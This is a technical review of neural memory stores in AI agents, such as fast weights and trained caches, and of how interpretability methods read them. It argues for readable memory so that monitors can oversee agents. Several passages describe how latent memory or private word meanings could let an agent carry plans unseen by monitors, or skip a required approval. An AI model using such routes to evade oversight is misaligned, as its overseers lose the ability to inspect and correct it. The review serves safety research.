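By these criteria, fast weights and generated adapters are mostly memory, while memory layers are mostly weights. In their survey, however, Zhoubian and colleagues count memory layers as memory, even if nothing updates them after training, because developers design them for storage and lookup. They exclude ordinary attention and MLP weights.

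Erasure is the least firm of these distinctions because the operator decides whether to erase the memory. In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues prefer "test time memorization" to "test-time training" because typically nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. Cai and colleagues reset their fast weights between sequences, and Feng and colleagues do the same to stop one document's content from leaking into the next. But an operator could instead save each user's fast weights and load them the next day. Each user would then have a separate version of the model, shaped by their own conversations.

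Developers can also move instructions from readable text into an adapter's weights. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for this conversion because they otherwise take up space in every conversation. A reviewer could read such a prompt before the conversion, but would have to test the adapter to learn how much of the prompt it preserved.

### What a tested checkpoint still guarantees

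Developers usually test a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, and then release it. With fast weights, the parameters after t tokens depend on the checkpoint W₀ and on all the text so far:

Wₜ = U(W₀, x₁, …, xₜ)

U is the rule that updates the weights as the model runs. A test of W₀ on short prompts examines the system before most of these updates. Two customers' copies of the same checkpoint will soon have different weights, and neither copy will match a digital fingerprint of the released file.

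A long prompt also changes what a fixed model does, and nobody calls the result a new model. Fast-weight updates are partly comparable, since in both cases the checkpoint and the full text determine the outcome. But a prompt stays available as text for as long as it affects the model, whereas fast weights can keep the effect of text that has left the attention window. If the operator has deleted the transcript, nobody can list what is still influencing the agent.

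Fast weights also complicate the white-box argument, in which gradient descent is the developer's tool for shaping behaviour. With fast weights, gradient descent keeps running after release, on text from users, websites and incoming emails. The loss rewards predicting that text or matching values to keys, not obeying the ban on emailing the press list. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift, instability and mismatched objectives as the main risks of writing memory this way.

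The outer loop in TTT-E2E partly addresses this problem, because it trains the starting weights so that the model performs well after updates. Developers could extend it to safety training, for example by penalising the model if it stops refusing harmful requests after 100,000 tokens. The experiments above measure prediction, recall and general knowledge, so they don't show whether refusals survive the updates.

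Reproducing a state requires the checkpoint, the complete text and the exact update settings. Li and colleagues found that a Titans model trained with 64-token chunks performed best when it also used 64-token chunks after training, so changing the chunk size changes the system being tested. Saving the state directly is simpler but takes storage space. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E updates 88 million numbers, which take up 176 megabytes per conversation at two bytes each.

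Operators can test saved states from long conversations as well as the original checkpoint. They can also reset the fast weights often, which erases the model's memory but restores exactly the weights the developer tested.

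## Which interpretability methods for weights carry over

Researchers have many tools for working out what a model's weights do but have tried few of them on external stores. Several work on embeddings and computed caches. Most of the tools are untested on trained caches and fast weights.

### What the methods read

Most tools that people describe as reading weights actually read activations. An inspector runs the model on an input and examines the vectors it computes along the way, so the result covers only what the weights did with that input. A few methods, such as matrix decomposition, need only the weight file.

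Computed caches, soft prompts and compression tokens are easier to study than fast weights because they already consist of activations or input vectors. Fast weights are actual weights, so an inspector has to decompose them directly or observe the reader model running with them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates the probability p that a vector h has some property, such as coming from a text that contains a prohibition:

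p = σ(w · h + b)

Gradient descent fits w and b to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe works if one direction separates vectors with the property from those without it, and new vectors resemble the labelled ones. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) cites studies in which simple classifiers recovered parts of speech and sentence structure from the vectors of single words. The direction for sex in clinical-trial embeddings is an example from vectors of whole texts.

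Probes should also work on computed caches, because an operator can run the model on thousands of labelled texts and save the caches. Producing labelled examples of trained caches takes far more compute. If each takes half an hour on eight H100 processors, as Eyuboglu and colleagues reported for Llama-8B, a thousand take 4,000 processor-hours.

A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that latent reasoning vectors may be decodable even when the model reaches its answer through a shortcut in the prompt or cache. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing such vectors had little effect on the answers. Researchers get stronger evidence that a model uses the information when they also change the vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that moving cached latent states along directions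 found by probes improved the models' reasoning without changing their weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and other dictionaries

Researchers call the set of directions in a sparse autoencoder its dictionary, and learning one takes a large sample of vectors. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which presents a kind of dictionary that takes less compute to learn, used activations from 1.28 million tokens for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. New vectors also have to resemble the sample for the dictionary to describe them well. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that describing prompts unlike the model's training data takes more directions and often leaves a larger error.

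People name the directions only after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that a label that works well on one dataset may fail on another. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a more serious problem. If automatic scores are as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

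*FAD-KV* (2026) applies dictionaries to computed caches. It fits one dictionary D to the keys and another to the values at each layer, using Wikipedia text, and represents each stored vector x by a short list of coefficients y:

minimise Σ ‖x − Dy‖², with at most s non-zero entries in each y

The dictionary is meant to save memory, so nobody has named its directions. Naming them would also be awkward because the system changes the dictionary as it runs. When no stored entry uses a direction, the system replaces it with a new one suited to the current text. An inspector would need a record of these replacements.

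A dictionary learned from ordinary text may not fit trained caches, because trained values can point in any direction, as *ReasonCACHE* notes. The keys may fit better, since Diaz found that they rotate much less than the values during training. If so, the dictionary would describe the part of the cache that changed least and miss much of what training added. An inspector could check this quickly by measuring how much of each key and value the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

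Learning a new dictionary from trained caches would take many caches. A cache with 2,048 positions provides 2,048 value vectors per layer, so matching ITDA's 1.28 million samples would take 625 caches. All the vectors from one cache also concern the same document. Hardalov and colleagues train a separate cache for each document in a collection, which could produce a more varied sample.

In the closest test for compression tokens, Tarasov and colleagues learned shared directions from one set of texts, but these directions barely worked on new texts. A better dictionary might still work, since the directions were not a sparse dictionary and the vectors came from cramming rather than from a trained compressor.

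*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) describes a more promising test on learned prompts for CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. The method expresses a prompt's embedding as a sum of a few concept embeddings, before and after tuning, and compares the two lists of concepts. Each concept embedding comes from a known word or phrase, so it already has a name. But the method depends on CLIP's encoder turning both prompts and concepts into embeddings of the same kind. A language model has no ready-made summary vector for a soft prompt, so the method would need adapting.

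### Projection onto the vocabulary

The simplest form of vocabulary projection, called the logit lens, takes an activation h and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words:

scores = W_U h

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, notes that this method needs no labelled examples or training. Researchers can also apply it to part of the weights, for example to see which words a single neuron promotes. The method assumes the vector is in the form the model's output layer expects.

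Even when that is true, the top word can be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the unfinished sentence "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for which the lens scores "bug" above "insect". All senses of "bug" share one row of W_U, so the score does not show which sense the model is representing. Some newer lenses first convert the vector with a map fitted to sample texts, but the choice of texts can then affect the resulting words.

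The method also works better for some tasks than for others. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) extracted vectors that captured the effect of fine-tuning. The vector from a model trained to behave safely projected onto words related to caution in several languages, but vectors for other tasks were unreadable.

Most search encoders don't predict words, so their embeddings have no matching unembedding matrix (W_U). In a computed cache, a simple lookup works only at the first layer, and the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can be misleading. Projection is worth trying on the fast weights written by In-Place TTT. Each update adds mixtures of the vectors of upcoming tokens, so projecting the change in the weights might reveal some of those tokens.

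### Causal patching

Causal patching, the copying method researchers used on the search encoder TAS-B, is the easiest of these methods to use on stores. It requires two comparable states and a model to run them in, but no theory of what the numbers mean.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, applied it to whole caches in October. They fine-tuned three models on 12 behaviours, one at a time, and then:

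1. ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt and saved its cache;
2. loaded that cache into the original model and had it write the answer;
3. repeated the experiment in the other direction, with the original model's cache in the fine-tuned model.

Habits such as always answering in German mostly moved with the cache, as did some harmful tendencies. When the original Qwen2.5 model answered from the cache of a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original model on its own. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly stayed in the weights.

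This seriously limits what an inspector can learn from text recovery. Such a cache could come from a harmless question in English and still make an unmodified model answer in German. An auditor could detect this by recomputing the cache with the original model and comparing the numbers.

The effect was concentrated at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt and in the standard markers around the user's message. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) likewise reports that caches store conclusions mainly on tokens that separate or gather up parts of a text. An inspector with limited time should probably start with those positions. Loos and Eberle tested only narrow behaviours in models of up to 8 billion weights, and found that more aggressively fine-tuned models relied less on the cache.

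One of the three models, Qwen3.5, provides evidence about fast weights because 24 of its 32 layers use linear attention with a version of the delta rule. Its results followed the same trends as the other two models, so a fast-weight state can carry a behaviour from one model to another. But the researchers copied whole states, so their results don't show which part of the matrix was responsible.

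Patching is harder to interpret in a trained cache because its positions do not correspond to particular words. Diaz's key swap was a patching experiment, though the two sets of keys were probably nearly identical. For embeddings and crammed vectors, researchers have removed directions or blocked attention and measured the effect.

### Decomposition of weight matrices

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple layers, each made from one column u and one row v, with a strength s:

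M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An inspector hopes that a few strong components explain most of what a weight matrix does. Of the stores compared here, only fast weights contain matrices that work this way.

*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports such an analysis of the memory matrices in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Most of each matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lay in one component whose direction did not depend on the prompt. The researchers call this the state sink. They separate it from the rest as follows:

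S = a v̄ᵀ + C

Here v̄ is the average value vector for that part of the model, estimated from other texts, and C is the remaining content. An inspector who looked only at the strongest component, the sink, would learn almost nothing about the stored text. But because v̄ can be estimated in advance, the inspector can subtract the sink and study C, which has only a few strong directions.

Those directions may not correspond to separate memories. The decomposition always produces directions at right angles, but the keys for two notes can overlap, as they do in the four-number memory of the previous section, so the method could not recover both of those notes as separate components.

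Liu and colleagues rewrote both parts of the image classifier ViTTT as linear attention, so its memory can in principle be traced to individual inputs. One part acts as a gate on the stored values, and the other works like linear attention over a sliding window. The shared memory in Universal Test-Time Training is harder to trace because Cai and colleagues add up the updates from all the layers in a group, and the sum does not show what each layer contributed.

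### Comparison before and after a change

Comparing a model before and after training isolates what the training added. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to get the model to explain the difference:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each on a known set of data.
2. Write a question about each change, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and its correct answer.
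3. Train a single adapter that makes each fine-tuned copy answer correctly when it is added.
4. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask about its training.

*Imprint Reader* (2026) also aims to describe changes in facts and behaviour from weight updates it was not trained on. The paper cites earlier work that identified an adapter's task from its weights alone.

These methods need many examples of changes with known causes, and fast weights could supply them easily. The original checkpoint is always available, and running the model on ten thousand known documents would produce ten thousand labelled changes. Each write under the delta rule is also just one column times one row. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) gives examples of adapter directions with this form that respond to recognisable inputs, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics.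 However, these examples are hand-picked, and a fast-weight matrix may combine thousands of writes.

Generated adapters are the best-tested case. Mansuri and colleagues averaged the vectors behind adapters made from physics papers in the same field, loaded the result and asked the model to name the field. A panel of language models accepted 73.3% of the names. The panel accepted none when the papers came from randomly chosen fields, so the model was not just producing plausible names for any mixture.

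Comparing numbers is much less useful for crammed vectors, because very different vectors can hold the same text.

### Trained verbalisers

A verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's vectors as input and describes them in words. An early version, LatentQA, learned from triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the activations came from prompts designed to contain a known attribute, such as a persona. It lists generalisation beyond the training data as one of the method's main difficulties.

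In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an oracle on a more varied set of about a million examples and tested it on information absent from the input text. In one test, researchers had fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, it answered questions about invented people whose details existed only in the fine-tuned weights, with accuracy of about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

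The oracle can also describe differences between activations. When it was given the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on an innocuous prompt, an auditing agent could typically use the oracle's description to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. But the oracle often gives an answer even when it has little basis for one.

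Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but such agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases. They also found that extra training on narrow tasks did not make oracles better than simple linear probes.

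An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. Such answers can be correct, but an inspector who already has the text learns nothing new from them.

Natural language autoencoders learn without questions and answers. In the method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model, R, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the error:

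L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the descriptions matched what the model was doing, the team edited one from a moment when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", which the description reflected. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

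An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from a description that contains false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A separate language model used the autoencoders' descriptions to answer classification questions about the source text, then checked each claim against that text.

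| Model described | Classification questions right | Claims false or unsupported | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions are therefore useful for identifying a topic but unreliable in detail. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

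The problem tends to get worse with training. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders and found that invention and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In an extreme case from the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training can also make an autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks, although the paper's extensions reduced false claims.

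Descriptions can still capture some important details. Lek and colleagues compared texts that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent it to Alice. After a few hundred training updates, the right description typically made the correct answer about three to eleven times as likely as the description of the near-identical text did. This suggests that a verbaliser might help distinguish the ban on emailing the press list from permission to email it, provided someone checks its claims.

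Existing verbalisers need adapting to most stores because they are built to take activations from a model's main stream, not separate keys and values or a matrix of fast weights. With a computed cache, an auditor can run the model on the text again and apply the verbaliser to the resulting activations. With a trained cache, the auditor can load it, ask a question and apply the verbaliser to the activations at the question's tokens. The low scores on the invented people suggest this could miss many facts.

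Another option is to train a decoder for the purpose. *LatentRAG* (2026) trains a search agent's model to turn the agent's latent thoughts and queries back into text. The compression model ICAE can also decode its own tokens, but when Mansuri and colleagues used it to name fields of physics, its labels were often too broad or too narrow. The decoder can be a different model from the one it describes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter decoder, trained to avoid errors and omissions, outperformed verbalisers built from the larger models whose activations it read.

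### Results by method and store

In this table, "partly" means the results were mixed or the test was on something closely related, such as the activations that produce a cache. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here tried the combination.

| Method | Embeddings | Computed caches | Trained caches | Compression tokens | Fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | shown, Ondov and colleagues | partly, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* | untested | untested | untested |
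| Dictionaries | shown, Park and colleagues | partly, *FAD-KV* | untested | fails, Tarasov and colleagues | untested |
| Vocabulary projection | untested | partly, Luo and colleagues | untested | untested | untested |
| Causal patching | shown, *Xetrieval* | shown, Loos and Eberle | partly, Diaz | shown, Tarasov and colleagues | partly, Loos and Eberle |
| Matrix decomposition | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | partly, *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* |
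| Comparison of states | shown, Morris and colleagues | partly, Karvonen and colleagues | partly, Diaz | fails, Tarasov and colleagues | untested |
| Verbalisers | partly, Ondov and colleagues | partly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | untested | partly, Mansuri and colleagues | untested |

The gaps may be due to a lack of research as much as to any special difficulty. Diaz notes that there is little interpretability research on prefix-tuning, the older technique behind trained caches.

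### Whether stores are harder to read than weights

Methods for interpreting weights are usually easier to apply to memory stores because the stores are smaller than the model's weights. *MemJev* (2026) describes a model with a fast-weight memory of about 12.6 million numbers, around 1/640 of the number of weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Compression tokens are far smaller still. Computed caches are the exception, since the cache for a very long text can take up about as much space as the model's weights.

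A bigger advantage is that an operator can remove a store and leave the rest of the system intact. Running the same request with and without a trained cache measures exactly what the cache changes for that request. Nobody can as cleanly remove from a model's weights everything it learned about one subject. The source of a store is also often known, so an inspector can edit that source and see how the store and the answers change. The equivalent experiment on ordinary weights would require repeating the training.

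Neural memory stores may be harder to interpret than weights because they differ between users and keep changing, possibly before anyone finishes studying them. If a store keeps no source text, there may also be no correct answer to check a description against.

Samples are scarce for some stores but not others. At 30,000 tokens a day, one person's conversations would produce 1.28 million cached positions in about six weeks, and a dictionary learned from them should work for everyone who uses the same model. Trained caches, soft prompts and fast-weight states are scarcer. A verbaliser can reduce the training needed if it works on new stores without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B in only ten processor-hours, and it worked to some extent on fine-tuned versions that were not used in its training.

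The strongest reason to expect difficulty is that a store affects behaviour only through the reader model. That model's weights determine how it uses each vector, so fully explaining the store's effects would also require understanding the weights. An inspector can avoid part of this problem by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the store. Text recovery, provenance and correction are already easier for a store with a saved source than for weights, but there is little reason to think that predicting behaviour in untested situations is easier.

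## Requiring readable memory and what it costs

Developers could avoid many problems with latent memory by having agents keep their lasting memory in words. The drawbacks depend on how strict this requirement is. Storing the source text next to a numeric memory takes almost no extra space, but replacing a compact cache with an equally short text summary can lose nearly half of what the model gains from having the document.

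### Text as working memory

The case for readable memory comes from an argument about reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a hard problem before they answer. Models that misbehave often write things like "Let's sabotage" first, so an automated monitor can read this text and flag bad intentions.

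Inside a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it at the next step. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text the model writes. Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. They expect people to be able to understand it by default, because models learn to write from human language.

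A latent store could get around this limit. If a late layer can save a vector that an early layer later reads, the model can carry a long plan forward without putting it into words. The position paper warns about models that reason in vectors but does not discuss memory that lasts between sessions. Extending its argument to such memory seems reasonable, because a monitor that reads the current session's reasoning could miss a plan saved as vectors in an earlier session.

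Vectors are attractive because each one can hold more information than a token. A Llama-3.1-8B token carries at most 17 bits. Kuratov and colleagues compressed about 4,900 bits of text into one input vector, which is the most that nearly 290 tokens could carry.

### Three possible rules

Under a text-only rule, an agent may keep notes and files but no vectors. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post, takes a similar position on reasoning. It urges developers to keep "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning or memory in vectors instead of words, out of frontier models. Other forum posts sketch architectures that would reduce the temptation to use neuralese, but they report no experiments. In one, the model writes many words at each step instead of one, and a second model paraphrases them before the first reads them back.

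A text-record rule allows vectors as an index, but the reader model may act only on text. An ordinary vector store already works this way. Banning the index as well would make some searches much worse, since keyword search scored less than half as well as embeddings in Park and colleagues' tests.

Under a kept-source rule, the reader model may act on vectors if the operator keeps their source text or has a tested decoder. Kfir and Kfir's plan to save caches beside the raw text would satisfy this rule. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly suggests that developers could intervene in training to keep reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it into text that a monitor can check.

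*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that if neuralese spreads, the decoders used to read it should detect deception at least as well as the best methods for reading text. This is hard, the post explains, because a decoder that learns to recover the request that led to a vector would output "Please write me secure code" both for a model that intends to comply and for one that intends to deceive the user.

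The table shows how the rules would apply to several stores.

| Store | Text only | Text record | Kept source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Vector store that returns text | banned | allowed | allowed |
| Saved cache of a text | banned | banned | allowed with the text |
| Trained cache | banned | banned | allowed with the document and training conversations |
| Fast weights kept between sessions | banned | banned | allowed with the checkpoint, full text and update settings |
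| MemGen's weaver | banned | banned | allowed with its training episodes or a tested decoder |

A sensible text-record rule would exempt exact caches, because they have the same effect as the text they came from.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model at release. They also ask developers to consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning cannot be monitored, and to explain the decision if they deploy it. They don't propose a fixed rule, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods.

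### Summaries and compact caches at the same budget

A fair comparison between a summary and a cache gives both the same number of positions in the reader model's context. At a 10% budget, a 10,000-token document becomes either a 1,000-token summary or a cache with 1,000 positions. Zweiger and colleagues made this comparison for Attention Matching, their method of keeping some original keys and refitting the values. QASPER contains questions about research papers, with answers scored by their word overlap with the right answer. LongBench v2 covers long documents, tables and code.

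| Test and model | No document | Summary, 10% | Cache, 1% | Cache, 10% | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, Qwen3-4B | 0.104 | 0.283 | 0.338 | 0.428 | 0.444 |
| QASPER, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.105 | 0.280 | 0.317 | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-4B | 17.0% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 70.2% | 72.3% |

In all three rows, a cache a tenth the length of the summary outperformed the summary. The LongBench result is less certain because it covers only 47 texts, which the researchers picked because the model needed them to answer correctly. The summary and the larger cache differ by 12 questions.

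Summaries did worst on patient records, where they were no better than having no records. These records are full of dates, diagnoses and doses, and a question can be about any of them.

The comparison may exaggerate the disadvantage of text, because small models wrote the summaries and the prompts were simple, such as "Summarize the following text". Laguna and colleagues also used small models but tried four more detailed prompts. They chose a concise prose summary for short articles and an itemised record, with a short line for each distinct item of content, for long documents. Summaries could match or beat Cartridges, the caches trained by gradient descent, on articles of roughly 8,000 tokens or fewer. Cartridges' advantage was clearest on documents over 100,000 tokens, particularly research papers and the Kalamang grammar book.

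### A worked example

Take a 10,000-token document and Qwen3-4B, which stores 73,728 numbers per token. At two bytes each, one cache position takes 147 kilobytes. To compare the formats, first calculate how much of the document's benefit each one keeps:

benefit kept = (score − score without document) / (score with full document − score without document)

For the summary on QASPER, this is (0.283 − 0.104) / (0.444 − 0.104), or 53%. The table assumes that QASPER's average scores hold for this document and that a token of text takes four bytes.

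| What the operator stores | Size on disk | Positions in use | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 kB | 1,000 | 53% |
| Cache, 1% | 15 MB | 100 | 69% |
| Cache, 10% | 147 MB | 1,000 | 95% |
| Cache, 10%, and source text | 147 MB + 40 kB | 1,000 | 95% |
| Full text | 40 kB | 10,000 | 100% |

Under the kept-source rule, the text adds only 0.03% to the size of the larger cache. The overhead of the stricter rules at equal performance is harder to estimate, because Zweiger and colleagues tested no summaries longer than 10% of the full text. A text that matches the larger cache must be longer than 1,000 tokens, but it need not exceed 10,000, because the full text scores higher than the cache. The reader model therefore has to read between one and ten times as many tokens as it would with the larger cache. To match the smaller cache, it has to read between ten and a hundred times as many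 as it would with that cache.

Longer texts also use more memory while the model runs. In the worst case, the full text needs 9,000 more positions than the larger cache, or about 1.3 gigabytes more memory for this document. On disk, text takes up far less space than either cache.

Building a compact cache takes time too. For a 60,000-token text and Gemma-3-12B, the fastest version of Attention Matching takes about 15 seconds in total on one H200 processor, and the slowest and most accurate version takes about 12 minutes. Zweiger and colleagues needed about five processor-hours to train a Cartridge for a 7,000-token article.

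An operator can also combine the two formats by keeping a text summary as the record and giving the model a compressed cache of that summary. On a set of articles averaging 6,340 tokens, the model answered 71.1% of questions correctly with the full text and 55.2% with a summary about a twentieth as long. Zweiger and colleagues then compressed the summary's cache to about 31 positions, and the model scored 55.0%. An inspector could read the summary in about a minute, but that would not establish how the model uses the cache.

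### Where text loses little

Much of the loss in these tests comes from throwing the original text away. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small model read a long document containing twelve facts, shortening its working memory as it went. One version repeatedly replaced that memory with a new summary. The other kept every passage in an archive and searched it when asked a question. The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often the model shortened its memory. The summary version recalled 33% to 56%, because each new summary could draw only on what earlier ones had kept.

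The archive takes up more disk space than the summaries, so the two were equal only in how much the model had to read. This hardly matters in practice because text costs so little to store. Text therefore does only slightly worse when a search can find the few passages that a question depends on. The gap is much larger when the answer draws on details scattered through a long document, or when the model has to learn a skill, such as translating Kalamang, from the whole document. Search can also miss indirect connections, like the one Memorilla made between low energy and a user's anaemia.

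Someone also has to decide what goes into the archive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, make this decision with a formula that an auditor can read:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

A language model rates the candidate note's future usefulness, U. Simple rules calculate the other scores: C for support in the conversation, N for novelty, R for recency and T for the type of information, with stable preferences scoring higher than passing moods. The system stores the note if S is above a threshold.

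This took 2.6 seconds per candidate, compared with 3.8 seconds for a system that leaves the whole decision to a language model. The rules accounted for less than 0.07 of the 2.6 seconds. The formula admitted 97% of the notes that the agent would need, but 58% of what it admitted was unnecessary. Readable rules can also miss serious errors. The support score measures word overlap, so a draft of the note about Maria that drops "not" from "Do not email the press list" still scores about 0.91 out of 1 against the original sentence.

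### Private meanings and omissions

One objection to relying on text is that a model could give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues consider this possible, and warn that training that rewards only results may cause a model's reasoning to drift away from legible English. The same could happen to an agent that writes notes to itself for months, and "Handle press as usual" might come to mean "skip Maria's approval".

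An operator can test whether an agent relies only on the ordinary meaning of its notes by having a different model paraphrase them. If the agent then behaves differently, it may have been relying on something else. The test requires an extra model call for each note, and the paraphraser may introduce errors, so it works better as a spot check than as proof. There is no equally simple test for latent vectors.

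Text can also leave out what matters. A chain of thought may contain only harmless reasoning while the harmful part stays in the model's activations. This is a smaller problem for memory than for reasoning because, if the weights stay fixed and the store holds only text, only that text carries over to a new session. A bad plan that the agent never wrote down is therefore lost when the session ends, although the agent may come up with it again.

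Efforts to make notes look good could weaken this advantage. Korbak and colleagues warn that training chains of thought to look safe may make them less faithful, and that showing them to users could put pressure on developers to do such training. Memory that customers can read would create the same pressure. Developers would need to avoid rewarding agents for notes that merely please the reader.

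### Privacy and inspection

Readable memory is also easier for a thief to use. Someone who copies a text store can read a client's plans immediately, while someone who copies embeddings or caches needs some skill and often access to the right model. But published attacks recover enough from embeddings and caches that storing memory in these formats gives little protection. Adding noise or merging vectors makes recovery harder, but for auditors as well as thieves.

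Encryption avoids this conflict because an operator can give the key to an auditor and withhold it from everyone else. The secret matrices in KV-Cloak could be shared in the same way, although that scheme proved breakable. A readable-memory rule can therefore allow encrypted files, provided that they decrypt to words and that someone other than the agent can decrypt them.

Deciding who should have the key is harder, because an assistant's notes may contain medical details or business secrets, and every additional reader is a risk. Two possible compromises limit this exposure. An automated monitor could read all the notes and show people only the ones it flags, but this depends on the monitor's accuracy. Alternatively, the customer could hold the key and give an auditor access for a particular investigation, which requires the customer's cooperation.

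### Memory in current products

Widely used agents still keep much of their memory as text. In 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool that lets a model create, read and edit files in the developer's storage. Its coding agent, Claude Code, reads project instructions from text files. Zweiger and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have traditionally summarised long conversations to shorten them.

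Some of these shortened conversations are unreadable to the customer. In late 2025 OpenAI added a function to its API that compacts a conversation and returns the result encrypted. The customer can send the result back to continue the conversation, but cannot check what was kept, correct mistakes, or tell whether it contains words or vectors. A customer who saves the original messages still has most of the source, but not any hidden reasoning.

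Critics of a readable-memory rule argue that competition will push developers towards latent formats anyway, and the results on long and dense documents give developers an incentive to use them. A commenter on *Reflections on Neuralese* hopes that developers will keep readable reasoning because it is useful in ordinary work. Readable memory is useful too, because engineers can debug a text file, customers can correct it, and a new model can read it without retraining. Text will probably remain the main record for most agents, but developers may well add latent copies where accuracy or speed matters enough.

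### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra showed how strongly researchers disagree about giving up readable reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a 1 September report in The Information, in which an anonymous source said that Astra used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer.

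A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. For example, a 32-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times has an effective depth of 6 + 3 × 20 + 6, or 72 layers. Looping lets a model do more computation per token without more weights, so it has less need to write down intermediate results. This makes a small model more capable, but it may leave less for a monitor to read.

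Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim reads this as an argument that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Pachocki gave an assurance that OpenAI will keep its models' reasoning interpretable.

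The reply did not satisfy some critics, who think that no company should give up any ability to monitor reasoning for better performance, because even a small step weakens the norm. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. Greenblatt also co-wrote that paper.

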